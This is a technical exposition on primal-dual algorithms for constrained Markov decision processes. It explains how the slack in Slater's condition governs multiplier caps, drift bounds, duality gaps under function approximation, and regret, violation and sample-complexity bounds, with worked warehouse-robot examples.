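Tightening the threshold to remove the remaining violation requires a higher cap because it reduces the slack. Ding and colleagues (2023) raise the threshold by less than ζ/2, which leaves a slack of at least ζ/2, and double the cap to 4/((1−γ)ζ). Vaswani and colleagues solve a model built from simulator data, where estimation errors can also reduce the slack. They ensure that at least half of the slack remains after both the tightening and these errors. Their proof sets the cap U to 8/((1−γ)ζ), which also allows for small random changes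 they make to the rewards.

With several constraints, the cap on each multiplier must exceed the largest optimal multiplier. The extra reward from violations x_i is at most the sum of λ_i* x_i, which is at most the largest λ_i* times the total violation. The rest of the lemma's proof carries over. *Primal-Dual Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* (Buckley, Papathanasiou and Spanopoulos, 2025) extends Vaswani and colleagues' method in this way. For d constraints and a fixed cap, the number of iterations in the extended method grows with d².

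### A cap below λ*

A low cap changes the problem the algorithm solves. If λ can take any value in [0, U], the smallest value of the Lagrangian for a policy π is V_r(π) − Ux, where x is again the violation. The algorithm therefore maximizes reward minus a penalty of U per unit of violation. If U is below λ*, some violation increases the reward by more than the penalty.

In the two-action example, apart from a shared constant, action 1 scores 10 − 0.1λ and action 2 scores 0.1λ. With a cap of 20, the scores at the cap are 8 and 2, so action 1 is better at every multiplier the algorithm may use. An algorithm that finds the best policy in each round therefore always picks action 1. The shortfall of 0.1 pushes λ up to 20, where it stays. The average violation remains 0.1 however long the algorithm runs and however small its step size.

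The reward bound still holds, since action 1 earns 10 while the constrained optimum is 5. The joint bound also holds, since the reward gap is −5 and the penalty for the violation is 20 × 0.1 = 2, which sum to −3. Only the conversion to a violation bound fails, because C is less than λ*. If the multiplier stays at its cap while the violation persists, C may be too small, but an infeasible constraint would produce the same pattern.

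A low cap still gives some protection. No policy can earn more than H above the optimum, so the joint bound implies

x ≤ (H + δ)/U,

whatever λ* is. A designer who tolerates a violation of about ε could therefore set U = H/ε without knowing the slack. For relaxed feasibility, Vaswani and colleagues arrive at a cap of the same order, 6.4/((1−γ)ε), by slightly loosening the threshold. Their iteration count then grows like 1/ε⁴, because the cap itself grows as ε shrinks.

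### A cap far above λ*

A high cap keeps the guarantee but can make it more expensive. For a target error ε in both reward and constraint value, Vaswani and colleagues prove that

T = (4U²/(ε²(1−γ)²))·(1 + 1/(U − λ*)²)

iterations are enough, with a step size of η = U(1−γ)/√T. The term with U − λ* matters only when the cap is close to λ*. When λ* = 50, a cap of 50.1 requires about 25 times as many iterations as a cap of 100. Well above λ* the count grows like U², so a cap of 200 requires about four times as many iterations as a cap of 100, and a cap of 2,000 about 400 times as many. These iterations run on a model that the algorithm has already built, so their main cost is computation. How many samples small slack requires is a separate question.

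The extra iterations come from the reward bound. With this step size, the reward gap is at most UB/(2√T), which grows with the cap U. The violation is at most UB/((U − λ*)√T), which falls towards B/√T as U increases. A larger cap makes the multiplier steps larger, so λ reaches λ* sooner but then moves around it in larger steps.

A large cap does much less harm if the step size does not depend on it. In the natural policy gradient run described above, λ never rises much beyond 100, so caps of 200 and 2,000 produce exactly the same policies. The published violation bound still gets worse as the cap grows, because the proof sets λ = U in the joint bound. But the joint bound allows any λ up to U, and if λ* is positive, setting λ = 2λ* gives a violation bound that depends on λ* instead of U.

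A high cap also lets errors in estimated values have a larger effect on the Lagrangian. An error of e in the estimate of V_c changes the estimated Lagrangian by λe, which can be as large as Ue. If e = 0.01, the change is at most 2 units of reward with a cap of 200, but it can reach 20 with a cap of 2,000, even though no policy in the two-action example can earn more than 10.

### What a wrong slack value does

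Suppose a designer sets U = 2H/ζ̂, where ζ̂ is the assumed slack. In the two-action example, the true slack is 0.1 and λ* is 50. The last two columns of the table apply to Vaswani and colleagues' algorithm. Iterations are counted relative to the correct slack.

| Assumed slack ζ̂ | Cap U | Iterations for the same target error | Violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2,000 | 100 times as many | Shrinks to the target |
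| 0.1 | 200 | 1 (baseline) | Shrinks to the target |
| 0.3 | 67 | About 0.1 times as many | Shrinks to the target |
| 0.4 | 50 | Theorem does not apply | No guarantee |
| 1 | 20 | Theorem does not apply | Stays at 0.1 |

Underestimating the slack preserves the guarantee but requires more computation. The increase is larger under strict feasibility, because the algorithm also makes its target error proportional to the estimated slack. The iteration count then grows like 1/ζ̂⁴, so assuming a tenth of the true slack multiplies the count by 10,000.

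Overestimating the slack can remove the violation guarantee altogether, but the effect depends on λ*. An overestimate by a factor of less than two keeps the cap above λ*, because the cap computed from the true slack is twice the bound H/ζ. In this example, even a threefold overestimate is harmless and saves iterations, because λ* is half of H/ζ. A tenfold overestimate produces the cap of 20 and the permanent violation. In the modified version of the example, where action 2 earns 9.6 and the slack is the same, λ* is 2, so a cap of 20 is well above it. A designer who is unsure of the slack should therefore use a value that is more likely to be too small than too large.

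## How slack keeps an uncapped multiplier from growing

Leaving the multiplier λ uncapped avoids the risk of setting a wrong cap. Its update then allows any nonnegative value, however large. But if some policy satisfies the constraint with slack ζ > 0, a large λ makes that policy score very well under the combined reward. The algorithm then shifts towards safe policies, and λ falls again. The designer does not have to know ζ, because it appears only in the proof.

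### The negative drift

The proof tracks λ²/2 as a Lyapunov function, a nonnegative measure of how far a system is from rest. Its drift is its expected change over one round, given the history so far. If the drift is negative whenever λ is large, λ cannot stay large for long.

Take the uncapped update λ_{t+1} = max(0, λ_t − η(V_c(π_t) − b)), and let B again be an upper bound on |V_c(π) − b|. Squaring both sides gives

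(λ_{t+1}² − λ_t²)/2 ≤ −ηλ_t(V_c(π_t) − b) + η²B²/2.

Suppose that π_t is the best policy for λ_t. It then scores at least as well as the policy π̄, whose margin is ζ:

V_r(π_t) + λ_t(V_c(π_t) − b) ≥ V_r(π̄) + λ_tζ.

The two reward values differ by at most H, so λ_t(V_c(π_t) − b) is at least ζλ_t − H. Therefore

drift ≤ −ηζλ_t + ηH + η²B²/2.

The first term grows with λ and the other two are constant, so the drift is negative once λ is slightly above H/ζ. A single update raises λ by at most ηB. The multiplier therefore stays below roughly H/ζ, which is also the crude bound on λ*. For the two-route robot, the reward values differ by at most 4 and the slack is 1, so λ stays below about 4 by the same argument.

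This argument only requires comparing π_t with π̄ under the current reward, not knowing λ* or the constrained optimum, so it still works if the reward function changes from episode to episode. Capped methods rely on converting a joint bound into a violation bound, which is difficult when the reward changes. Yu, Bae and Lee (2026), in *Near-Optimal Primal-Dual Algorithm for Learning Linear Mixture CMDPs with Adversarial Rewards*, explain that the conversion would require comparing each episode with the best safe policy for that episode's reward, which the agent sees only after the episode.

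### From the multiplier to violation and regret

An uncapped multiplier also keeps a full record of past violation. Every update satisfies λ_{t+1} ≥ λ_t − η(V_c(π_t) − b), and summing from λ_1 = 0 gives

Σ_t (b − V_c(π_t)) ≤ λ_{T+1}/η.

This inequality fails with a cap, because shortfalls that occur while λ is at U don't increase λ. Without a cap, a step size of η = 1/√T and a multiplier of order H/ζ give a cumulative violation of order H√T/ζ.

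In the two-action example with H = 10 and ζ = 0.1, let T be 1,000,000 and η be 0.001. The algorithm picks action 1, with a shortfall of 0.1 per round, until λ reaches 50. This takes 500,000 rounds and produces a cumulative violation of 50,000, half the bound. In the modified version with λ* = 2, the violation levels off at 2,000 after 20,000 rounds.

The regret bound does not need slack. The comparison with π* from the previous section also works without a cap, and it limits the regret to ηB²T/2, which is B²√T/2 when η = 1/√T. In drift-plus-penalty methods, each decision minimizes an upper bound on the drift plus a weighted loss.

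### Random constraints and small steps

*Online Convex Optimization with Stochastic Constraints* (Yu, Neely and Wei, 2017) applies the argument to a learner that picks a point from a convex set in each round before seeing that round's loss. The losses may change arbitrarily, but the constraint functions are drawn independently from one unknown distribution, and the learner must satisfy the constraint defined by their expectation. Slater's condition here means that some fixed x̂ in the set satisfies this expected constraint with slack ζ.

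The paper calls its multiplier a virtual queue because constraint violations accumulate in it like waiting jobs. The queue length multiplies the constraint and √T multiplies the loss, so a queue of length √T/ζ corresponds to λ = 1/ζ.

Because the constraint is drawn at random each round, x̂ may violate it in a particular round. But λ_t depends only on earlier draws, so it is independent of the current one. The expected product of λ_t and x̂'s margin is therefore still at least ζ times the expected λ_t. An adversary who chose the constraint after seeing λ_t could make x̂ violate it exactly when λ_t was large. Shie Mannor and colleagues showed in 2009 that no algorithm can guarantee sublinear regret and violation when losses and constraints both vary arbitrarily.

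The learner also moves only a short way in each round, so its point is not the best one for the current multiplier. Comparing it with x̂ therefore adds a term that depends on the squared distance between them. Over a window of consecutive rounds these terms largely cancel, leaving at most T times the squared diameter of the set, however long the window. With a one-round window, the proof shows the queue falling only above a threshold of order T/ζ, which is too high to be useful. With a window of √T rounds, the threshold is of order √T/ζ, and above it the queue falls by at least ζ/2 per round on average. Much longer windows raise the threshold again, because the queue can grow a lot within them.

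A random process with such a drift can still climb above the threshold by chance, but large excursions are exponentially unlikely. Yu, Neely and Wei prove this in a lemma and obtain expected regret of order √T and expected violation of order √T/ζ, apart from a factor in the violation bound that grows with log(1/ζ). The regret bound does not depend on the slack ζ, and their algorithm does not need a bound on the optimal multipliers as input. Yu, Lee and Lee (2026), in *Constrained Online Convex Optimization without Slater's Condition*, observe that the slack term is the only negative term in this drift bound and replace it with a regularizer.

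Tightening the constraint to remove the remaining violation reduces the negative drift. *Online Convex Optimization with Stochastic Constraints: Zero Constraint Violation and Bandit Feedback* (2023) tightens it by C/√t in round t, where C is a constant. At least half of the drift remains once C/√t is at most half the slack ζ, which happens from round (2C/ζ)² onwards. With C = 1, this is round 400 for a slack of 0.1 and round 40,000 for 0.01.

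### Relative entropy and mixing with a uniform policy

Many CMDP algorithms multiply action probabilities by exponential factors, and for them relative entropy takes the place of squared distance. For a single decision, the relative entropy of π̄ with respect to π is

KL(π̄‖π) = Σ_a π̄(a) log(π̄(a)/π(a)).

The exponential update chooses the π that maximizes the combined value minus KL(π‖π_t)/α, where α is the policy's step size. If the multiplier update then uses the new policy π_{t+1}, the drift bound becomes

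drift ≤ −ηζλ_t + ηH + η²B²/2 + (η/α)(KL(π̄‖π_t) − KL(π̄‖π_{t+1})).

Over a window, the last term adds up to at most η/α times the relative entropy at the window's start, which can be very large. If π̄ always takes action 2 and the current policy takes it with probability p, the relative entropy is log(1/p). After a long period in which action 1 scored better, p might be e^(−1000), making the relative entropy 1,000. A value this large reflects a real delay in switching to action 2, the same delay that let λ climb to about 100 in the natural policy gradient run.

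To limit the delay, the algorithm replaces π_t with (1−θ)π_t + θ·uniform before each update, where θ is a small mixing weight. With n actions, every probability is then at least θ/n, so the relative entropy is at most log(n/θ). For two actions, T = 1,000,000 rounds and θ = 1/T, this bound is about 14.5. Each mixing step can increase the relative entropy by at most θ log n, for a total of at most log n over the T rounds. With α = η = 1/√T and windows of √T rounds, the drift argument gives an upper bound of about 250 on λ in the two-action example with ζ = 0.1.

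The basic regret argument does not need mixing, because its comparison with π* starts in the first round, when the policy is uniform and the relative entropy is at most log n. The drift argument does need it, because it must be able to start a window in any round where λ is large, whatever the policy is by then.

Squared distance would avoid the problem because it is bounded on the set of probability distributions. *Online Primal-Dual Mirror Descent under Stochastic Constraints* (Wei, Yu and Neely, 2019) instead uses relative entropy and mixing for decisions that are distributions over d options. Its bounds then grow with log d, whereas the constants for squared distance grow in proportion to d.

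### Bounded multipliers instead of slack

If the rewards are fixed and λ* is finite, an uncapped multiplier stays bounded even at zero slack. The proof tracks the squared distance from λ_t to λ* instead of to zero. If the algorithm finds the best policy in each round and uses η = 1/√T, then λ_t ≤ 2λ* + B throughout the run. The proof doesn't carry over to arbitrarily changing rewards, because there is no single λ* to measure the distance from.

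Wei and colleagues therefore look at stretches of √T rounds. For each stretch, they consider the problem of minimizing the average expected loss under the expected constraints. They assume that every such problem has optimal multipliers and that one constant M bounds them all. Slater's condition implies this assumption, with M at most 2F/ζ if no loss exceeds F in absolute value.

The assumption also covers equality constraints, which Slater's condition excludes. Suppose the warehouse robot must spend exactly 30 of its 100 steps charging, on average. No policy can strictly satisfy both "at least 30" and "at most 30", so writing the constraint as two inequalities leaves zero slack. A single equality instead has one multiplier, which may be positive or negative. If one policy charges for 20 steps and another for 40, the dual function eventually rises as the multiplier moves in either direction,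 so the optimal multipliers are bounded. Wei and colleagues tested their algorithm on a simulated data center in which groups of servers had to consume fixed shares of a budget. The algorithm's electricity spending was close to that of the best fixed allocation chosen in hindsight.

Their proof bounds the drift through the dual function D. In the simplified setting where π_t is the best policy for λ_t, λ_t(V_c(π_t) − b) equals D(λ_t) − V_r(π_t), so

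drift ≤ −η(D(λ_t) − H) + η²B²/2.

If a strictly feasible policy exists, D(λ) is at least ζλ, which recovers the earlier bound. Otherwise, the proof uses the convexity of D. A convex function whose minimizers form a bounded set must rise outside that set, and it keeps rising at least as fast further out. So there are constants ℓ and σ > 0 such that, at any distance greater than ℓ from the optimal multipliers, D exceeds its minimum by at least σ times that distance. The proof then uses σ in place of ζ.

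The proof shows only that σ and ℓ exist, and M does not determine them. In the modified two-action example, λ* is 2 for every slack, so M = 2 always works. But D rises from its minimum at rate ζ, so σ may be 1, 0.1 or 0.01 while M stays at 2. The violation bound is still of order √T, but its hidden constant grows as σ shrinks. The theorem also requires the same σ and ℓ to work for every stretch of rounds. Wei and colleagues can compute the constants only under a further assumption about how D behaves near its minimum.

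### The argument in constrained reinforcement learning

*Upper Confidence Primal-Dual Reinforcement Learning for CMDP with Adversarial Loss* (Qiu, Wei and colleagues, 2021) applies these tools to tabular CMDPs with unknown transitions, arbitrarily changing losses and random constraint signals. In each episode, the algorithm picks an occupancy measure consistent with some plausible transition model, using the mixed previous measure as the reference for relative entropy. Over T episodes, regret and cumulative violation are both of order H|S|√(|A|T), up to logarithmic factors, where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions.

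The multiplier update applies one episode's constraint signal to the next episode's occupancy measure, so the violation bound also depends on how much the occupancy measure changes between episodes. The algorithm limits this change by revising its set of plausible models only when the number of visits to some state-action pair has doubled.

In the setting Qiu and colleagues study, a feasible tabular CMDP with only inequality constraints, their assumption of bounded multipliers is equivalent to Slater's condition, as shown earlier, although they describe it as weaker. The unknown rate σ affects the hidden constant and also limits the confidence parameter, an input that sets the width of the plausible set. The theorem requires this parameter to be at most 1/(4 + 8H/σ), which is about 0.0012 for H = 10 and σ = 0.1. A designer who does not know σ can choose a much smaller value without widening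 the set much, since the width depends on the parameter only through its logarithm, but cannot check that the value is small enough.

Yu, Bae and Lee return to Slater's condition and study transitions that are linear in known features. The agent knows neither the safe policy nor ζ. They mix the policy in every episode and add a regularizing term to the multiplier update. The multiplier stays of order H²/ζ up to logarithmic factors, and the violation bound over K episodes contains a term of order H³√K/ζ. The regret bound contains H⁵√K/ζ², so here small slack weakens the reward guarantee as well. The policy steps grow with the multiplier, and the error they cause grows with its square. The paper's main bound, √(d²H³K) for d features, does not depend on ζ, but it applies only when d is at least of order H^(7/2)/ζ², a threshold that quadruples when the slack is halved.

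## What function approximation does to the slack and the bound

A table with an entry for every state and action can represent any policy. Large problems have too many states for a table, so the agent uses function approximation, computing its policy and value estimates from a limited set of features or with a neural network. The policies it can represent may not include the safest ones, which would reduce the usable slack. The value estimates also contain errors, and because the agent maximizes r + λc, the multiplier λ magnifies errors in the estimates for c.

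### Slack within a restricted class

Suppose the warehouse robot's designer makes its network give each route a probability of at least 0.2 so that the robot keeps exploring. The safest policy the network can represent takes the long route with probability 0.8 and has 1.6 expected collisions. The slack falls from 1 to 0.4, and the crude bound H/ζ rises from 100 to 250. If the minimum probability is 1/3, the slack is zero, and if it is any higher, the network can't meet the limit.

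The agent must be able to choose the strictly feasible policy used in the bound on λ*, so a cap on the multiplier for a network policy has to use the largest margin that the network can achieve. A safe hand-written controller doesn't show how large this margin is if the network can't imitate the controller.

A restricted policy class can also create a duality gap, the difference between the minimum of the dual function and the best reward of a feasible policy in the class. Suppose the network can only represent policies that always take the same route. Its best feasible policy is the long route, which delivers 6 parcels. The minimum of the dual function is still 7⅓, so the gap is 4/3. This gap arises from using a single network, and randomly drawing one of two stored networks at the start of each episode would close it.

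### The duality gap for parameterized policies

*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) bounds the loss from function approximation. It first proves strong duality for unrestricted policies with continuous states and actions, a result that *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (2019) restates for safety problems. The occupancy measures still form a convex set, so the best achievable reward v(τ) is still a concave function of the tightening τ. But with continuous actions v can be infinitely steep at zero slack, so the proof uses Slater's condition, which finite problems did not need.

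They call a class of policies ε-universal if, for every policy π, it contains a policy π_θ whose action probabilities differ from those of π by at most ε in total in every state. These differences compound as the agent moves through the states, but discounting limits their effect, so the occupancy measures of π and π_θ, scaled to sum to one, differ by at most ε/(1−γ) in total.

Let both signals lie between 0 and 1, and multiply all values by 1−γ so that they do too. Replacing a policy by its imitation then changes each value by at most e = ε/(1−γ). With one constraint, the theorem follows in three steps, where D_θ is the dual function for the restricted class:

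1. Imitation lowers V_r by at most e and λV_c by at most λe, so D_θ(λ) ≥ D(λ) − λe − e.
2. D(λ) − λe is the dual function of the problem with threshold b + e. Its minimum is v(e), so the minimum of D_θ is at least v(e) − e.
3. Loosening the threshold from b + e back to b raises the optimum by at most λ_e*·e, where λ_e* is an optimal multiplier for the tightened problem.

A smaller class can't raise the dual function, so

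v(0) ≥ min D_θ ≥ v(0) − (1 + λ_e*)·ε/(1−γ).

The approximation error therefore counts once for the reward and λ_e* times for the constraint. The best feasible policy in the class obeys the same lower bound, because a policy in the class that imitates an optimal policy for threshold b + e is feasible for b. So the duality gap is at most (1 + λ_e*)e. Paternain and colleagues state the theorem for unscaled discounted totals, but on that scale the error terms need another factor of 1/(1−γ).

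The slack enters through λ_e*. The tightened problem has slack ζ − e, so λ_e* is at most 1/(ζ − e). For ζ = 0.1, this gives:

| Value error e | Remaining slack | Largest possible gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.099 | 0.011 |
| 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 1.05 |

The last row is useless, since no value exceeds 1. With γ = 0.99, even the middle row requires ε = 0.0001, so the network must match any policy's action probabilities to within one part in ten thousand in every state. If e exceeds ζ, the tightened problem has no feasible policy, and the theorem gives no guarantee.

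Paternain and colleagues illustrated the effect in a grid world with two bridges, where the agent had to avoid the unsafe bridge with 99% probability. They merged grid cells into larger and larger blocks and required the agent to use the same action probabilities throughout each block. The duality gap grew with block size, and with the largest blocks the agent could not learn a successful policy.

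Their conclusion that parameterization loses almost nothing depends on ε being small, and they concede that it may not be for common networks. Such networks output only the mean, and sometimes the variance, of a distribution over actions. If a robot can pass a crate on the left or the right, no single bell curve over steering angles can represent an even mix of the two, however large the network is.

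### How the cap enters the covering number

In a linear CMDP, the agent knows d features φ(s,a), and the transition probabilities are linear in them:

P_h(s' | s,a) = φ(s,a)·ψ_h(s'),

where the vectors ψ_h(s') are unknown. The reward and the constraint signal are linear in φ as well. The expected total after taking action a in state s, written Q(s,a), is then also linear in φ, so the agent only has to estimate d weights per step for each signal. For the combined signal r + λc the weights are w_r + λw_c, which can be up to 1 + λ times as large as the bound on either.

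To estimate the weights, the agent regresses the values of observed next states on the features. But it computed those values from the same transitions, and standard error bounds require a value function chosen before seeing the data. Proofs therefore bound the error for every function in a finite set, chosen so that any value function the algorithm might produce is close to one in the set. The smallest size of such a set is the covering number N. The error bound grows in proportion to √(log N), and so does the optimistic bonus, which the agent adds to uncertain estimates to encourage exploration.

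A policy that always takes the best action for r + λc can change abruptly when λ changes slightly. As λ passes 4/3, the warehouse robot switches routes and V_c jumps from 96 to 99, so a fine grid of multipliers does not give a fine grid of value functions. In 2022, Arnob Ghosh, Xingyu Zhou and Ness Shroff solved this with a softmax policy, which takes each action with probability proportional to exp(α(Q_r + λQ_c)). For the robot's choice of route, V_c then changes by at most 9α/4 per unit of λ.

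If both Q estimates change by x, the exponent changes by up to α(1 + λ)x. With the multiplier capped at U, the grid of weights must therefore be finer by a factor of about α(1 + U). The weights have d dimensions, so the 1 + U factor adds roughly d·log(1 + U) to log N. Cutting the slack to a tenth raises the cap tenfold but adds only about 2.3d to log N.

*Provably Efficient Representation Learning for Low-Rank CMDPs* removes this dependence by making α inversely proportional to 1 + H + U. The softer policy then loses at most 2H(1 + H + U) in combined reward over the whole run. According to the same paper, the 2022 method has regret and violation of order d^(3/2)H²√K/ζ over K episodes.

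### Why mixing slowed the rate to K^(3/4)

When rewards change arbitrarily between episodes, the drift argument replaces the cap and requires mixing the policy with a uniform one. Yu, Bae and Lee (2026), in *Primal-Dual Policy Optimization for Linear CMDPs with Adversarial Losses*, show that this mixing greatly increases the covering number N. Without mixing, a series of exponential updates reduces to one exponential of a sum, which a few weights describe. Each mixing step adds a constant between two multiplications, so the policy becomes a weighted sum of many exponentials, with weights that depend on past estimates. After n mixing steps, their bound on log N is of order n²d². Mixing in every episode would make the bonus grow in proportion to K, which is too large to be useful.

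They therefore mix only once every K^B episodes, where B is between 0 and 1. The choice of B balances two costs:

- **Estimation error.** With K^(1−B) mixing steps, the bonus grows like K^(1−B). Its sum over the run is of order K^(1−B)·√K = K^(3/2−B).
- **Violation.** Between mixing steps, the multiplier can grow to order ηK^B, where η is its step size. Dividing by η gives a cumulative violation of order K^B.

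The two exponents are equal at B = 3/4, so both terms are of order K^(3/4). In a run of 100 million episodes, the algorithm mixes every million episodes, and K^(3/4) is 1,000,000, compared with 10,000 for √K.

The slack ζ appears in the leading term of the violation bound, dH⁵K^(3/4)/ζ. The multiplier is of order H²/ζ, and dividing it by the step size 1/(H²K^(3/4)) gives H⁴K^(3/4)/ζ. The remaining factor of dH arises because the algorithm resets the policy and the multiplier about dH times, up to logarithmic factors, as its data accumulates, and violation can build up again after each reset. In the regret bound, the slack affects only terms of order K^(1/4) or smaller.

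Linear mixture CMDPs avoid the problem. In these, the agent is given features φ(s' | s,a) of the whole transition, and P_h(s' | s,a) = φ(s' | s,a)·μ_h for a single unknown vector μ_h. Because μ_h does not depend on the value function, the agent can fit each episode's transitions with the value function it had for that episode, which depends only on earlier transitions. In a linear CMDP, the weights change with the value function, so the agent must refit all its old transitions with the newest value function.

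Linear mixtures don't require a covering number, so Yu and colleagues, in their paper on that setting, could mix in every episode and obtain a √K rate. Ding and colleagues' 2020 method also handles linear mixtures, with fixed rewards and a cap of 2H/ζ, and its regret and violation are of order dH³√K. Yu and colleagues leave open whether √K is possible for linear CMDPs with changing losses, although other regularized methods reach that rate in linear CMDPs without Slater's condition.

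### Learned features and the 1/ζ factor

A low-rank CMDP has the same structure as a linear one, but the agent doesn't know the features and must choose them from a set of candidates. The algorithm in *Provably Efficient Representation Learning for Low-Rank CMDPs* looks for features that predict next-state values well even for the hardest value function in a test class. It then updates a softmax policy and a multiplier capped at U = 2H/ζ.

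The algorithm adds the same bonus to its reward and constraint estimates, so the bonus on the combined signal is 1 + λ times as large. Errors in the learned features grow by the same factor. After k rounds, the feature-learning error is of order d²/√k. It affects the value estimates through its square root, which shrinks like k^(−1/4), and summing over K rounds gives K^(3/4). Multiplying by 1 + U gives the theorem's bound, which is the same for regret and violation:

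H³d²|A|^(3/2)K^(3/4)/ζ,

where |A| is the number of actions and the bound omits a constant and a logarithmic factor. For H = 10, the multiplying factor 1 + U is 201 when ζ = 0.1 and 2,001 when ζ = 0.01.

The violation bound does not need the factor of 1/ζ. The joint bound in the proof is proportional to 1 + U, and dividing it by U to get a violation bound cancels the dependence on the slack up to a constant. In *Primal-Dual Representation Learning for Low-Rank Constrained MDPs*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) carry out this cancellation for discounted problems. Their regret bound is of order √K/ζ, and their cumulative violation bound is of order √K.

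Fitting a full model of the transitions also improves the rate. The squared prediction error then falls like 1/k, so the value errors fall like 1/√k and add up to √K. But this rate applies only to the policies the algorithm returns, not to the random actions it takes to gather data. When regret and violation include those from running an exploratory version of each policy, the best rate for both is K^(3/4).

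The other low-rank paper also leaves exploration out of its totals. Each round uses 2H + 1 trajectories, but only one is included in the totals. With H = 10, a robot could collide in the other 20 without adding to the reported violation.

### When the hard-violation guarantee begins

A second algorithm by Zhou and colleagues targets hard violation. In each episode, it tries multipliers in increasing order from zero and runs the first resulting policy whose pessimistic estimate of V_c is at least b. If no policy passes, it runs the one for the largest multiplier, U = K^(1/4). With high probability, only episodes where no policy passes can violate the constraint.

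Values lie between 0 and 1 here, and the slack is on the same scale. Suppose the capped policy falls short by x. Leaving estimation errors aside, it scores at least as well under the combined reward as the strictly feasible policy, whose reward value is at most 1 higher. Hence U(ζ + x) ≤ 1, or

x ≤ 1/U − ζ.

Once Uζ reaches 1, only estimation errors can cause a violation. Before that, the theorem falls back on the trivial fact that K episodes have a total violation of at most K. Since U = K^(1/4), the theorem says nothing useful until K reaches 1/ζ⁴:

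| Slack ζ | Episodes needed before the bound can say anything |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10,000 |
| 0.01 | 100,000,000 |

The warehouse robot's slack of one collision in 100 steps is 0.01 on this scale. At one episode per minute, 100 million episodes would take about 190 years.

The fallback is looser than necessary. Summing x ≤ K^(−1/4) − ζ over the K episodes gives at most K^(3/4) − ζK, which never exceeds 27/(256ζ³). For ζ = 0.01, this limit is about 105,000, while the fallback gives 100 million.

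Estimation errors are the larger obstacle. They add a term of order |A|d^(5/2)√K/(1−γ)² to the violation bound. Even ignoring constants and logarithms, with four actions, ten features and γ = 0.9, this term exceeds K until K reaches about 16 billion. The regret bound is of order K^(3/4) because a Lagrange multiplier as large as K^(1/4) scales estimation errors that total √K.

The next table compares how the bounds depend on K and ζ, leaving out all other factors.

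| Setting | Method | Control of λ | Regret | Violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, fixed rewards | Ghosh, Zhou and Shroff | Cap 2H/ζ | √K/ζ | √K/ζ |
| Linear, changing losses | Yu and colleagues | Regularizer | K^(3/4) | K^(3/4)/ζ |
| Linear mixture, fixed rewards | Ding and colleagues | Cap 2H/ζ | √K | √K |
| Linear mixture, changing rewards | Yu and colleagues | Regularizer | √K/ζ² | √K/ζ |
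| Low-rank, episodic | *Provably Efficient Representation Learning for Low-Rank CMDPs* | Cap 2H/ζ | K^(3/4)/ζ | K^(3/4)/ζ |
| Low-rank, discounted | Zhou and colleagues | Cap 2/ζ | √K/ζ | √K |
| Low-rank, discounted, hard violation | Zhou and colleagues | Cap K^(1/4) | K^(3/4) | √K/ζ + 1/ζ⁴ |

Zhou and colleagues say they include the 1/ζ factor on the √K term in the last row for presentation, and their proof does not need it.

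### What can be checked for a neural network

Slater's condition is the easiest of these assumptions to check. A designer can fix a network's weights, run it for many episodes and average its constraint values. If the average is far enough above b, the network is strictly feasible with high confidence. Its margin then gives a lower bound on the usable slack, which is enough to set a cap on the multiplier. But a failed search for a safe network doesn't show that none exists, since training may have missed one.

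Other assumptions can be refuted but not confirmed. The convergence theorem of Paternain and colleagues requires the learning algorithm to come within a fixed distance of the best Lagrangian value for every multiplier. Finding a policy that does better by more than that distance would refute this, but confirming it would mean solving a nonconvex problem exactly. Both low-rank theorems require the set of candidate features to contain the true features. Poor predictions on new data can refute this, but good average predictions don't confirm it, because errors may remain in states that the current policy rarely visits. ε-universality is even harder to confirm because it concerns every possible policy in every state.

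A designer can bound a network's covering number, N, using the number and size of its weights. But for a network with a million weights, log N is typically a million or more, so the error bound is uninformative without at least about a million samples.

The hard-violation theorem also assumes that the best action's optimistic score exceeds the others by a fixed gap. This assumption is poorly suited to constrained problems, where the best policy often has to mix actions. For example, the robot's two routes tie at exactly λ* = 4/3, the multiplier the search is meant to find.

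Both low-rank papers tested neural versions that their theorems don't cover. *Provably Efficient Representation Learning for Low-Rank CMDPs* replaced the search for the hardest value function with a simpler prediction task and tested the method on a simulated combination lock that the agent sees only through images. When the lock had 6 steps, the method came close to the maximum reward of 1 within the safety limit, but with 12 steps it earned only 0.02. Zhou and colleagues replaced the exact model fitting and removed the cap on the multiplier. In a simulated navigation task, learned features reduced the average safety cost from 27.9 to 16.5, but each method had only three runs, and the standard deviations were 19.0 and 12.7.

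## How many more samples small slack requires

If the returned policy may violate the constraint by up to ε, the slack ζ hardly affects the number of samples needed. If the policy may not violate the constraint at all, that number grows like 1/ζ² in the worst case, and no algorithm can avoid this.

### Relaxed and strict feasibility with a simulator

Vaswani and colleagues study an algorithm with access to a simulator, which accepts any state and action and draws a next state from the true transition probabilities. The algorithm knows the reward and constraint signals, so it only has to estimate the transitions. With S states and A actions, it queries each of the SA state-action pairs N times, builds a model from the observed frequencies and runs the primal-dual method on that model. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the total number of samples is

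SA/((1−γ)³ε²) for relaxed feasibility,

SA/((1−γ)⁵ε²ζ²) for strict feasibility.

The relaxed sample count matches the known minimum for an unconstrained Markov decision process. The best earlier bound for a model-based method was S times as large.

Strict feasibility takes 1/((1−γ)ζ)² times as many samples as relaxed feasibility, where ζ is the slack. This factor is the square of the crude bound on λ*. For γ = 0.9, it is 100 when ζ = 1 and 10,000 when ζ = 0.1. With a target error of ε = 0.1, relaxed feasibility takes about 100,000 samples per state-action pair, while strict feasibility takes about 10 million when ζ = 1 and a billion when ζ = 0.1.

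When values are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the slack is (1−γ)ζ and the factor is one over its square. A slack of 1% on this scale therefore means 10,000 times as many samples, whatever the discount factor.

### Why a tolerated violation removes the slack

Both sample counts follow from the same estimate. With N samples per pair, a policy's value in the model differs from its true value by about 1/√(N(1−γ)³). Keeping this error below α requires N of order 1/((1−γ)³α²), and the two goals differ only in how small α must be.

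For relaxed feasibility, the algorithm solves the model with a threshold of b − 3ε/8 instead of b. The true optimal policy π* still meets this threshold if its constraint value in the model is too low by 3ε/8. The model's optimum is therefore at least as good as π*, apart from errors in the reward values. The returned policy may fall short of b by 3ε/8 because of the lower threshold, by another 3ε/8 because of estimation error, and by ε/4 because the primal-dual method stops after finitely many rounds. These add up to ε, so α only needs to be of order ε.

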